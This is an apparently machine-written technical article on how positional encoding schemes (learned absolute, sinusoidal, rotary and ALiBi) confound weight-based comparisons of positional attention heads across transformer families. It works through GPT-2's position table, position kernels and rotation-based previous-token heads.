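# Positional encoding schemes as a confound when comparing positional attention heads across model families

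## Positional heads and why the positional scheme confounds comparisons of their weights

A transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, processes the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) in parallel. Its central operation, attention, compares tokens by their content and ignores their order, apart from a mask that hides later tokens. A separate positional scheme supplies the order, and this scheme differs between models. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to its input, Llama rotates some internal vectors by an angle that grows with position, and BLOOM lowers the attention score of two tokens in proportion to the distance between them.

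Under any positional scheme, training tends to produce some attention heads that attend by position, for instance always to the previous token. Mechanistic interpretability researchers want to find these heads and compare them across model families. They can run the models and record where each head attends, or they can analyze the weights directly. Analyzing the weights takes less compute, but the results depend on the positional scheme as well as on what the head does. An analyst who overlooks this can mistake a difference between schemes for a difference between heads.

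### What an attention head computes

Inside the model, each token has a vector, x, of hundreds or thousands of numbers. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector. Its query weights W_Q turn the vector at position i into a query, qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, and its key weights W_K turn the vector at every position j into a key, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ. The attention score between positions i and j is the dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in the query (often 64 or 128).

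The causal mask then removes every token after position i. The softmax exponentiates the remaining scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which yields positive attention weights that add up to one. Three tokens with scores 4, 1 and 1 get weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. Adding the same number to all three scores would leave the weights unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The head uses the weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds the result to the vector of token i.

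Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that queries and keys need not appear in this account at all. Written out, the dot product is xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ, and the two weight matrices in the middle collapse into one:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ / √d, with M = W_Qᵀ W_K.

Each entry of the query-key matrix M couples one coordinate of the query token's vector with one coordinate of the key token's vector. M is generally not symmetric, so token A can score highly as a key for token B even if B does not score highly as a key for A.

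### Heads that attend by position

Let the distance Δ be the query position minus the key position, so that the previous token is at Δ = 1. A previous-token head puts most of its attention on that token, while a local head spreads its attention over a window of nearby tokens. Both are relative-position heads, which are heads whose attention depends mainly on Δ and little on which tokens are there. Real heads seldom fit one type exactly. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the previous-token head attended mostly to the previous token, and to a lesser extent to the current token and the token two positions back.

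*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports eight strongly selective previous-token heads in Pythia 1B, nine in OLMo 1B and eight in OLMoE 1B-7B, compared with three or four induction heads in each model. Halving the selectivity threshold raised the previous-token counts to 13, 11 and 12, so they depend considerably on the threshold chosen.

Previous-token heads are best known for supporting induction, the copying of earlier patterns. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B and, later, A again. When the model reads B, a previous-token head records in B's vector that A came before it. At the second A, a head in a later layer (the induction head) has a query that matches keys marked "preceded by A", so it attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that this circuit might account for most of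 a model's ability to learn from its context, though they rated their evidence for large models as correlational. Later work has made that claim look too strong, although the copying circuit itself is not in dispute. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that disabling another group, the function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, significantly degrades few-shot accuracy in Pythia 6.9B.

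Researchers usually identify a previous-token head by its behaviour. The previous-token score is the average attention weight that the head gives to Δ = 1 over a set of texts. A head that attends nowhere else scores 1, and a local head that spreads its attention evenly over five tokens scores 0.2. Researchers prefer to test on random tokens, to keep ordinary word patterns out of the measurement. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) describes a typical set-up, which averages the score over 128 sequences of 200 tokens, each made by repeating 100 random tokens. The repetition lets the same run reveal induction heads. In that study, the previous-token scores fell gradually from the top head downwards, with no gap to mark where the class ends.

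The score describes a head's behaviour but not how the weights produce it. This ambiguity has already caused confusion about induction heads. The forum post *Some common confusion about induction heads* separates the behavioural definition from the mechanistic one, under which only the two-head circuit counts, and notes that other arrangements of heads can produce the same copying.

### Reading a head from its weights

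A weight-only probe classifies a head from its weights, with no training and no forward pass (running the model on text). Elhelo and Geva (2024) argue for this approach in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. Heads can behave differently on different inputs, so a test set may miss part of what a head does. Full coverage might require running the model over its entire training corpus, which takes a lot of compute and is impossible if the corpus is not public. The examples that activate a head can also mislead people interpreting them.

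Results from their own method, MAPS, suggest that the aim is realistic. MAPS rates each head for operations such as mapping a country to its capital. In Llama-3.1 8B, most of these ratings correlated at 0.71 to 0.95 with what the heads produced when the model ran and each head attended only to the word in question. But MAPS uses the value and output weights, which determine what a head copies once it has attended somewhere. Rotary embeddings and distance penalties act on the attention scores and do not change the values, so a country-to-capital rating should be roughly comparable between GPT-2 and Llama. This reasoning does not extend to probes of the query and key weights, because those weights help determine the attention scores.

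*Autonomy-of-Heads* (August 2026) is a current example of a query-key probe. It sorts heads into retrieval heads, which need distant context, and streaming heads, which need only recent tokens. For each head, it takes the singular values of M (the factors by which M stretches vectors along its main directions), scales them to sum to one, and computes the exponential of their entropy, called the effective rank. The effective rank is near 1 if a single direction dominates and 64 if 64 directions count equally. In each layer, the heads with the lowest effective rank are classified as retrieval heads and the rest as streaming heads. The classification step takes the frozen query and key weights and a budget for the number of retrieval heads, but doesn't use position. This may do little harm within one model, where the heads being ranked share a positional scheme, but it could distort comparisons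 of effective rank between families with different schemes.

Probes of this kind work from M because the individual numbers in W_Q and W_K are partly arbitrary. Double every query weight and halve every key weight, and all scores stay as they were. More generally, multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix G and W_K by the inverse transpose of G. This is a change of basis: it alters both matrices, and the alterations cancel in the product,

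(G W_Q)ᵀ (G⁻ᵀ W_K) = W_Qᵀ W_K = M.

Training could have ended at any of these versions. Hengyu Li's preprint *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (July 2026) is the most direct comparison of query-key matrices across positional schemes. In its numerical check, a random G changed the lengths of the weight columns but left M and its eigenvalues the same to within about 10⁻¹⁴.

### Three places where position can enter

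The formula with M alone contains no position. Elhage and colleagues left it out deliberately, on the grounds that several methods were competing and would complicate the equations. Putting it back gives

score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ R_Δ (W_K xⱼ) / √d + b_Δ, with xᵢ = cᵢ + pᵢ.

Here cᵢ is the content of the token's vector, and pᵢ is a vector that depends on the token's position. R_Δ is a rotation and b_Δ is a number; the rotation's angles and the number both depend on the distance. So position can enter through the input vectors, as a rotation between query and key, or as a number added to the score. Each of the four schemes below uses one of these and omits the other two (p = 0, no rotation, or b = 0).

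| Scheme | Where position enters | Example families | Relation to M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute embeddings | Input vectors | GPT-2, OPT, GPT-Neo | Positional preference passes through M |
| Sinusoidal encodings | Input vectors | The original Transformer of 2017 | Positional preference passes through M |
| Rotary embeddings (RoPE) | Rotation between query and key | Pythia, Llama, Gemma, Qwen | M omits the rotation |
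| ALiBi | Number added to the score | BLOOM, MPT | The penalty lies outside M |

A model can also do without any explicit positional encoding. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) proved that the first layer of a model with only a causal mask can recover each token's absolute position, and that later layers can then add a distance-dependent term to their scores. The mask is enough because a head that attends equally to all tokens up to position i gives the first token a weight of 1/i, which identifies i.

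Most current open models use rotary embeddings. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Jiguo Li, 2026), a single-author survey completed with the AI coding tool Codex, compiles the schemes that developers had disclosed by 7 August 2026. Llama 3, Gemma, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 all use some form of rotation, but they apply it differently. GLM-5 keeps 64 rotated dimensions next to 192 unrotated ones, and DeepSeek-V3 makes a similar split. Qwen3.6 rotates part of each vector in its full-attention layers and mixes these with layers of linear attention, which needs less compute. Kimi K3 gives its full-attention layers no explicit position and relies on the gating and decay in its other layers to convey order. The schemes used in closed models such as GPT-4 are not public.

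An analyst who develops a query-key probe on GPT-2 and then applies it to a current open model is therefore almost always moving to a different positional scheme.

### The confound

A confound is a factor that varies with the thing being compared and also independently affects the measurement. Suppose a statistic of M differs between the previous-token heads of GPT-2 and those of Llama. The statistic alone cannot show whether the heads perform different functions or perform the same one, with only one model routing position through M.

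Two invented examples, which leave out the factor √d, show how the size of M can mislead. The first is a local head in an ALiBi model. Every entry of its M is zero, so its scores depend only on the distance penalty. At a penalty of 0.5 per token the score is −0.5Δ, and in a long text the softmax gives 39% of the attention to the current token, 24% to the previous one and 14% to the one before that. The second head is in a model that adds position vectors to its input, and two coordinates of every token vector hold the position number and the constant 1. The only nonzero entry of its M is 0.5, which multiplies the query's constant by the key's position number. The score is 0.5j, which equals 0.5i − 0.5Δ, and the softmax cancels the term 0.5i because it is the same for every key. The two heads therefore have exactly the same attention pattern and previous-token score, but an analyst who judged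 them by the size of M would conclude that the first was inactive and the second active.

Rotary embeddings produce the reverse case, in which heads with the same M behave differently. A rotary model groups the coordinates of the query and key into pairs and rotates each pair at its own fixed rate per token of distance. Suppose a head responds only to a component all tokens share, so that content plays no part, and its query and key point one radian apart within a single pair. If that pair turns by one radian per token, the rotation closes the gap at Δ = 1, and the score peaks on the previous token (and again about every six tokens, since the rotation repeats). If the same weights are placed in a pair that turns by 0.01 radian per token, the peak moves to 100 tokens back. Both heads have the same M, and therefore the same value for any statistic computed from it, because a dot product does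 not depend on the order of the coordinates.

Moving weights from one pair of coordinates to another is a change of basis that leaves M unchanged. If no rotation is applied between query and key, the scores don't change either, which was the original reason for trusting M. Under rotary embeddings, the scores do change. Hengyu Li used this kind of shuffle as a control on two Pythia models, permuting the rotated coordinates to scramble the pairing while keeping M fixed. Rotation speeds also differ between rotary families. Llama 3 sets them with a constant of 500,000 instead of the classic 10,000, which slows a pair in the middle of the head by a factor of about seven. The same M can therefore produce different scores in two rotary models.

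Families also differ in training data, size and normalisation, any of which might shift a weight statistic too. Kazemnejad and colleagues wanted to isolate the positional scheme but found no public language models trained with the different schemes on the same data, so they trained their own, with about 107 million weights each. To compare heads across schemes, they fed the models the same input and measured the distance between their attention distributions. Those distributions already include the effects of any positional vectors, rotations or penalties, including effects that do not appear in M. This method requires a forward pass, which a weight-only probe is meant to avoid.

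## GPT-2: learned position vectors added to the input

GPT-2 learns a table of 1,024 position vectors, one for each input position, and adds the vector for position i to the vector of the token at that position. In GPT-2 small, the version used in most of the work below, each vector has 768 entries, and the model has 12 layers of 12 heads. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), a study of small transformers with the same kind of table, points out that the entries are free parameters with no built-in geometry, so any spatial pattern in them must come from the training data.

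The query-key matrix M therefore contains no information about distance on its own. Reversing the table of position vectors, so that the first position received the vector of the last and so on, would leave every M unchanged, but a first-layer head that had favoured recent tokens would now favour the earliest ones. An analyst has to combine M with the position vectors to find out which distances a head favours. In the first layer, the weights are enough for this, because the input to each head is just a token vector plus a position vector.

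### The first-layer score in six terms

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) worked this out for GPT-2 small in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*. They first had to deal with LayerNorm, which brings vectors to a standard size before each attention layer. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Every step except the division can be folded into the query and key weights and their biases. In this section, M includes those steps, and the input to the head is x/σ.

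GPT-2 also adds learned biases to its queries and keys. The key bias raises all of a query's scores by the same amount, so the softmax cancels it. The query bias b_Q does not cancel, because its dot product with a key depends on the key. Writing a for W_Kᵀ b_Q, the score before the division by √d (which is 8 here) is

(cᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀ M (cⱼ + pⱼ) / (σᵢσⱼ) + aᵀ(cⱼ + pⱼ) / σⱼ,

where c is the token vector and p the position vector. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms.

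| Term | Formula | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Token-token | cᵢᵀ M cⱼ / (σᵢσⱼ) | The key's token, given the query's token |
| Position-position | pᵢᵀ M pⱼ / (σᵢσⱼ) | The key's position, given the query's position |
| Position-token | pᵢᵀ M cⱼ / (σᵢσⱼ) | The key's token, given the query's position |
| Token-position | cᵢᵀ M pⱼ / (σᵢσⱼ) | The key's position, given the query's token |
| Token bias | aᵀ cⱼ / σⱼ | The key's token, whatever the query |
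| Position bias | aᵀ pⱼ / σⱼ | The key's position, whatever the query |

The separation is imperfect because σⱼ, the standard deviation of the sum cⱼ + pⱼ, depends on the token as well as the position. Rare tokens have vectors with a larger variance (the rank correlation between a token's frequency and its variance is −0.63), so the same position vector counts for somewhat less when it is added to a rare token's vector. The query's σᵢ is the same for every key. A large σᵢ shrinks the four terms that contain M but does not change the two bias terms.

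LayerNorm has a more unusual effect at the first position, whose vector has an exceptionally high variance. The position score there is negative before scaling, and dividing it by a large σ brings it close to zero, which can put it well above the scores of other keys. Kamoda and colleagues interpret this as a built-in switch that lets heads direct attention to the first token. The last position has a very low variance, and its position-position scores stay flat around zero. They suspect that this position is undertrained, since GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens and was never trained to predict a 1,025th. Neither position reliably shows how a head treats distance in the rest of the text.

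Kamoda and colleagues subtracted each term from the attention score and measured how much the attention weights changed. The token-token term, the two purely positional terms and the token bias all had relatively large effects, while the two mixed terms contributed less. This makes it easier to identify positional heads, because if the mixed terms were large, a head's preference for one distance over another would change with the tokens, and describing the head by distance alone would make little sense.

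### What the position terms favour

Kamoda and colleagues show their results mainly for heads 1 and 7 of the first layer (GPT-2's layers, heads and positions are usually numbered from 0). The position bias rises almost steadily with the key's position, so the most recent tokens that the query can attend to score highest, much as they do under ALiBi's distance penalty. Unlike ALiBi's penalty, GPT-2's bias is learned in training and is only approximately linear.

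With the query at position 500, the position-position term rises and falls in waves along the text and is high near the query. When the two terms are added, the softmax concentrates attention on nearby tokens and almost entirely suppresses the waves further back.

All of that comes from the weights, so Kamoda and colleagues checked it against GPT-2's attention at position 500 in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The prediction was good for head 7 but failed for head 1. Head 1 scores identical tokens highest, and its token-token scores run from −47 to 127, compared with roughly −40 to 0 for its position-position scores over most of the text. The current token always matches itself, so content can easily override the positional preference. Head 7's token-token scores have a narrower range, −35 to 31, and favour tokens that belong together. For the fragment "iens", the highest-scoring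 entry in a vocabulary of 50,257 is "sap", as in "sapiens".

Both heads have position terms that favour close tokens, but only head 7 behaves accordingly. An analyst also has to consider the range of the content scores, because classifying the heads by position terms alone would put head 1 in the wrong class.

The position bias also complicates comparisons between families. It comes from b_Q and the key weights but lies outside M, so any statistic of M omits part of GPT-2's preference for recent tokens. Kamoda and colleagues note that recent models such as Llama 3 and Gemma have no bias terms in these layers. One way to include GPT-2's bias is to append a constant 1 to every normalised query vector, which turns the bias into an extra row of M. The singular values of the enlarged matrix then reflect the bias. Eigenvalues would not, because they require a square matrix, and padding the enlarged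 matrix with a column of zeros gives the eigenvalues of M plus a single zero, whatever the bias is.

### The helix

The structure of the position table helps explain the line and the wave. In GPT-2 small, the table contains 1,024 vectors with 768 dimensions each. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, shows that three dimensions explain about 90% of the variance. In those three dimensions, the positions lie along a helix, except for the first and last positions. The token vectors lie mostly outside this small subspace, so position and token information remain distinguishable after the vectors are added.

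Each coordinate of GPT-2's learned position vectors, plotted against position, looks roughly like a sine wave. *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1*, a forum post, describes the waves as having the same period but different phases. A helix viewed from different angles would show the same pattern.

The link to attention takes a little algebra. Take an idealised helix whose vectors are

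pⱼ = (r cos ωj, r sin ωj, hj),

so that two coordinates go round in a circle and the third advances steadily. If M rotates the circular part by an angle φ, the position-position score is r² cos(ωΔ − φ), which depends only on the distance Δ. If the bias vector a points along the axis, the position bias is proportional to j, which is a straight line. So a table of absolute positions can support a preference for relative distance, and one curve can supply both of the components that Kamoda and colleagues found.

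A slow helix cannot easily single out one token. Suppose, for illustration, that one turn takes 400 tokens. If φ puts the peak of the cosine at Δ = 1, the values at Δ = 0 and Δ = 2 are 0.9999 of the peak, so the head would need enormous weights to separate neighbours there. The curve is steepest a quarter turn from the peak, where the gap between adjacent tokens is about 127 times larger. A head can use this steep stretch to prefer more recent tokens, but then the current token scores higher than the previous one.

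Position vectors can produce sharper attention peaks in other models. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* describes a small attention-only model with two layers. When the model was run with position vectors only, its previous-token head gave practically all of its attention to Δ = 1. Another head in the same layer gave 0.59 to Δ = 2, 0.28 to Δ = 1 and 0.10 to Δ = 3. Adding the token vectors made both peaks less sharp. This may be partly because LayerNorm divides the position vector by a larger number when a token vector is present.

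The position tables differ even among GPT-2 models. Of nine versions, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford, all but GPT-2 XL show a clear helix. The Stanford helices have more turns and are less smooth, and three dimensions capture less of their variance. Two heads with the same M could therefore attend most strongly at different distances in two GPT-2 models, even though the models share a positional scheme.

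### Position kernels in the first layer

A position kernel describes how a head's attention varies with distance when content is held fixed or averaged out. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, computed such kernels for the first layer of GPT-2 small. The division in LayerNorm is again the obstacle, because it makes the position part of each key depend on the token at that position.

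Gibson fixes the query position i and approximates each key as the sum of two parts. The content part is the key that token j would have if it were at position i. The position part is W_K(pⱼ − pᵢ), scaled by a typical vector length that does not depend on the token. Token vectors vary in length, so this typical length can be off by about 20%. The resulting error is small when the key is close to the query, because pⱼ − pᵢ is then small, and most first-layer heads give most of their attention to the last 50 tokens. The approximation also requires token and position vectors to be nearly perpendicular, as they are in GPT-2 small, where their cosine similarity stays below 0.15.

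Each score is the sum of a position part and a content part. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so the attention weight on key j is proportional to a position factor times a content factor. The position factors, rescaled to sum to one, are the kernel, which is the attention pattern the head would have if every token in the text were the same.

Gibson compared the approximate attention with the true attention on 100 texts from OpenWebText, using six heads (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) that all spread their attention widely. The typical difference was 0.05, so the approximation puts about 5% of the attention in the wrong places. This figure may not hold for narrow heads, which are the closest to previous-token heads, and would need to be checked for them.

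The kernels have three shapes:

- Heads 3, 4 and 7 are local and concentrate on roughly the last five tokens.
- Heads 0, 1, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 decay slowly, over something like 50 tokens.
- Heads 5 and 11 are close to uniform over the whole text.

The kernels tend to keep their shape as the query position changes, and they depend only weakly on the query token. This is an empirical result about GPT-2 that the architecture does not guarantee, because a table of absolute positions would allow a head to look three tokens back at position 200 and thirty tokens back at position 600.

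A kernel describes the positional part of a head but not how much that part matters. Heads 1 and 5 both attend to earlier copies of the current token. Their kernels show that head 1 attends more strongly to nearby copies, while head 5 attends to copies almost anywhere. Calling head 1 a relative-position head because its kernel decays would repeat the mistake described above.

### Why deeper heads are harder

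None of the first-layer kernels isolates the previous token. The best-known previous-token head in GPT-2 small is head 11 of layer 4 (L4H11), which gives almost all of its attention to Δ = 1. Average attention peaks at Δ = 1 in 69 of the 144 heads, but this is a loose criterion, and few of them attend to the previous token nearly as exclusively as L4H11.

By layer 4 of GPT-2, four layers have already added their outputs to each token's vector. Each layer consists of attention heads followed by an MLP, a small network that transforms every token's vector separately, and both pass on position information. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) notes that when a first-layer head in GPT-2 produces different outputs for the same token type, the difference is the position vector multiplied by the head's value and output weights.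 Gemma-2, which uses rotary embeddings, keeps absolute position out of the values. L4H11 in GPT-2 therefore receives the original position vector mixed with many processed copies of it. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) remarks that previous analyses had looked only at the position vectors at the input, and it separates position from context in the later layers too.

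The clearest causal evidence that the processing matters comes from another positional pattern, the attention sink, in which many heads give a large share of their attention to the first token whatever it is. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced it to the first position's vector, as transformed by the first MLP. They define the transformed vector as MLP(p) + p, where p is the position vector and MLP(p) is the first MLP's output for p alone. They intervened on the model while it processed 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, drawn from ordinary language, mathematics and code. The table gives the average attention that tokens in the second half of the input gave to the first position, over all heads in eight of the twelve layers.

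| Intervention | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's own vector to zero | 0.561 |
| Give the first position the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Exchange the two raw position directions in the first MLP's output | 0.557 |
| Exchange the two transformed position directions there | 0.035 |
| Set the query biases to zero in every layer | 0.251 |

The sink depends on position, not on the token. Exchanging the transformed directions nearly removes it, while exchanging the raw ones has almost no effect. This contrast calls for some caution because the size of each exchange depends on how much of the MLP's output lies along the exchanged directions. If little of it lies along the raw vectors, the raw exchange was small to begin with. The result for the transformed directions does not have this problem, and it is enough to show that later heads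 use a position signal that the raw table does not contain. The query biases also matter, as they did in the first layer, and M again omits them.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested only the sink. For previous-token heads, the evidence is a set of fairly direct but informal experiments on a small number of prompts. One experiment gave each run of ten neighbouring positions the same averaged vector. M multiplied by these vectors cannot distinguish two keys in the same run, yet L4H11 still found the previous token almost perfectly. Another experiment left the table intact but prevented every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3, which disrupted L4H11's pattern. The head evidently gets its precise information from earlier heads, not from the table.

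Some of those earlier heads work differently from L4H11. One can estimate the position vectors that reach a later layer by feeding GPT-2 a single token repeated 1,024 times and subtracting the average vector. At layer 2 the vectors again form a helix in nearly the same three dimensions as the original, but the curve is different. Head 2 of layer 2 uses the curve's steep side, so its scores rise towards the most recent token. The head also gives low scores to tokens that match the current one, including the current token itself, so the previous token scores highest. This fails when a word occurs twice in a row, because the previous token then matches the current one and also gets a low score.

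If every token is the same, the penalty for matching applies to every key and the softmax cancels it. A kernel computed on such text should peak at the current token, even though the head attends to the previous one on ordinary text. Averaging over varied texts would keep the penalty, because the current token always matches itself and most other tokens do not match it. For such a head, holding content fixed and averaging over it would therefore give different kernels.

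### Reading distance from M in GPT-2

Before anyone compares M from a GPT-2 head with M from another family, M has to be applied to the position vectors that the head actually receives. Let p̃ᵢ be that vector for position i, divided by a typical σ. The positional score is

S(i, j) = (p̃ᵢᵀ M p̃ⱼ + aᵀ p̃ⱼ) / √d.

S is a table with one row per query and one column per key. All pairs at the same distance lie on one diagonal, so the average along a diagonal gives the head's preference for that distance:

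K(Δ) = average over i of S(i, i − Δ).

The softmax of K then estimates the position kernel. If the scores on one diagonal still vary widely around their average after correcting for amounts shared by a whole row, the head is responding to absolute position, and K does not summarize it well.

Adding the same amount to all of a query's scores leaves the softmax output unchanged but shifts a plain average. The head in the earlier example, whose score is 0.5j, has an equivalent penalty of 0.5 per token. Averaging each diagonal over its whole length gives a penalty of only 0.25 per token, because long distances occur only for queries late in the text, where all scores are high. Using the same set of query positions for every distance gives the correct 0.5. Leaving out the first and last positions avoids the outliers in GPT-2's table.

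For the first layer, p̃ comes directly from the table, so the procedure uses only weights. For the second layer, the transformed vector of Ran-Milo and colleagues may approximate p̃ without needing any text. Its median cosine similarity with the change that the position vector causes in the first MLP's output exceeds 0.82 at every position. Including the first layer's attention and normalisation lowers the median to 0.76 at the first position. Only that position allows a clean comparison, because later positions also take in information from other tokens. The approximation probably gets worse with each further layer. By layer 4, an analyst would normally estimate p̃ from activations, which requires running the model, so the probe no longer uses only weights.

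Even with good estimates of p̃, L4H11 may look less positional than it is. Averaging the position vectors in groups of ten just before layer 2 ruined L2H2's attention pattern, but doing the same just before L4H11 made little difference to that head's pattern. L4H11 seems to rely on information that earlier previous-token heads added to each token's vector, and that information probably depends on which tokens are present. So a flat K for a deep GPT-2 head is weak evidence that the head ignores distance, and researchers should check its previous-token score before classifying it.

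## Sinusoidal encodings: fixed position vectors added to the input

The original Transformer also added a position vector to every token vector, but it took the vectors from a formula instead of learning them. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, grouped the coordinates into pairs and gave each pair its own frequency θ. At position j, a pair contains the two numbers

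(sin jθ, cos jθ).

In a model whose vectors have D entries, pair t has the frequency θ = 10000^(−2t/D), with t running from 0 to D/2 − 1. The base model's vectors have 512 entries, or 256 pairs. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token and repeats about every 6.3 tokens, while the slowest repeats about every 60,000. Jiguo Li compares the pairs to clocks running at different speeds, with the fast ones distinguishing neighbouring positions and the slow ones covering longer distances.

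Vaswani and colleagues chose this formula partly because they expected it to let the model easily learn to attend by relative position. They also trained a version with learned position vectors, which translated almost equally well. This similarity in translation quality does not show whether the heads in the two versions had similar weights.

### A previous-token head made of rotations

Moving one position forward adds θ to the angle, so it rotates the pair. By the addition formulas for sine and cosine,

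(sin (j+1)θ, cos (j+1)θ) = R (sin jθ, cos jθ),

where the 2×2 matrix R has the rows (cos θ, sin θ) and (−sin θ, cos θ). R is the same at every position. *The Impact of Positional Encodings on Multilingual Compression* (2021) proves the general version, in which a shift of k positions is a rotation by kθ.

Suppose first that M is the identity matrix, so the head takes the dot product of two position vectors. The score is then the sum of cos(Δθ) over all pairs. As *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) points out, this sum depends only on the distance. It is highest at Δ = 0 and is the same for the previous token and the next one.

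A previous-token head needs the peak one step further back. To get it, place the matrix R for each pair along the diagonal of M and fill the rest of M with zeros. M then moves the key forward by one position before comparing it with the query:

pᵢᵀ M pⱼ = pᵢᵀ pⱼ₊₁ = Σ cos((Δ − 1)θ).

Every cosine in the sum reaches its maximum at Δ = 1. If the rotation is by rθ instead, the peak is r tokens back. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) uses such rotations to prove that an attention layer can approximately delay its input by r positions.

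A head in the base model has 64-dimensional queries and keys, so M has rank at most 64 and can include only 32 of the 256 rotation blocks. Using several blocks distinguishes the previous token from distant ones better than using one. With only the fastest pair, the score is 1 at the previous token and 0.96 seven tokens back, because the pair rotates almost a full turn between those positions. With the 32 fastest pairs, the score is 32 at Δ = 1, about 26 at Δ = 0 and Δ = 2, and about −14 at Δ = 7.

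This is a derivation, not a measurement. It shows one way to build the head, and training could find another.

### Why such a head can look symmetric

Any M is the sum of a symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (M − Mᵀ)/2. The symmetric part gives a pair of vectors the same score in both orders, while the antisymmetric part reverses the sign. For a single rotation block, the symmetric part has cos θ in both diagonal entries, and the antisymmetric part has sin θ and −sin θ in the other two. The score splits accordingly:

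cos((Δ − 1)θ) = cos θ cos(Δθ) + sin θ sin(Δθ).

The first term comes from the symmetric part and peaks at the current token. The second comes from the antisymmetric part and moves the peak to the previous token. Without the antisymmetric part, the head would attend to the current token instead.

Hengyu Li measures the balance between the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of M with the directional fraction, which is the Frobenius norm of the antisymmetric part divided by that of M. For one rotation block, this fraction is |sin θ|, which is 0.84 at θ = 1 but only 0.10 at θ = 0.1. Both blocks produce a score that peaks exactly at the previous token, but the block with θ = 0.1 looks almost symmetric by this measure.

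A matrix with random directions has a directional fraction of about 0.71, because its two parts have equal size on average. Among the 256 pairs of the base model, only the seven fastest have a sin θ above that value. Even a previous-token head that gives equal weight to the 32 fastest pairs has a directional fraction of 0.58. An analyst who treated values below the random level as evidence of content matching would misclassify this purely positional head.

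The directional fraction can also be the same for heads that attend different distances back. A block that puts the peak r tokens back has a directional fraction of |sin rθ|, so a head that attends ten tokens back at θ = 0.1 gets 0.84, the same as a previous-token head at θ = 1. Transposing M turns a previous-token head into a next-token head, since the score becomes the sum of cos((Δ + 1)θ), but it leaves the directional fraction, singular values and eigenvalues unchanged.

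Hengyu Li describes matching adjacent position vectors under learned absolute embeddings as a symmetric operation similar to content matching. The derivation supports this for slow frequencies, such as those of the helix in GPT-2's position table. At θ = 1 the operation is mostly antisymmetric, so the description cannot be assumed to hold for every model that adds position vectors to its input.

### The cost of using slow frequencies

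Neighbouring tokens are hard to separate at low frequencies, as with GPT-2's helix. For one rotation block, the score at Δ = 1 exceeds the score at Δ = 0 by 1 − cos θ, which is roughly θ²/2 when θ is small. At θ = 0.1 the difference is only 0.005. At a frequency ten times lower, the scores must be scaled up about a hundred times as much to produce the same difference.

The table shows the multiplier w that a single block would need to give the previous token nine times as much attention as the current one. That ratio requires a score difference of ln 9, about 2.2, after division by √64.

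| θ | Tokens per turn | Directional fraction | Score at Δ = 1 minus score at Δ = 0, for w = 1 | w needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 12.6 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 144 |
| 0.1 | 63 | 0.10 | 0.0050 | 3,500 |
| 0.01 | 628 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 350,000 |

Using the 32 fastest pairs allows a much smaller multiplier, about 2.8 on each block. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* describes a related problem with long texts. With a single frequency, the difference between adjacent position vectors shrinks in proportion to 1/T as the text length T grows. The proof avoids this by using a number of frequencies that grows at least logarithmically with T.

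Token content can also help a head attend to the previous token, as it does for head 2 of layer 2 in GPT-2 small. Such a head would not need very large weights, but its preference for the previous token would no longer be visible in the position terms alone.

This suggests that a sharp previous-token head in the first layer of a sinusoidal model should rely mostly on high-frequency sine-cosine pairs, and should therefore have a fairly large antisymmetric part. Examining a trained model's weights could test this prediction.

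### Evidence from trained models

Sinusoidal models develop sharp positional heads. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French. They followed the base set-up of the 2017 Transformer, which implies sinusoidal encodings, although they do not mention the positional scheme separately. They studied the encoder, which reads the source sentence. It has 48 heads and no causal mask, so a head can attend to the next token as well as the previous one.

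Voita and colleagues counted a head as positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position was always the previous or next token. A head could meet this criterion with a weight of only 0.3 on the previous token, as long as its other weights were smaller. But every positional head's largest weight averaged more than 0.8 for all three language pairs. Together, the 90% threshold and the 0.8 average imply a previous-token score of roughly 0.7 or more for heads that attend to the previous token.

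These heads also mattered for translation. Voita and colleagues gradually removed heads while continuing to train the encoder, and those with clear positional or syntactic functions were among the last removed. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the English-Russian model's BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. With 17 heads left, a model trained on film subtitles still performed every head function the researchers had identified. When fewer remained, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations too, so a head's class can change during further training.

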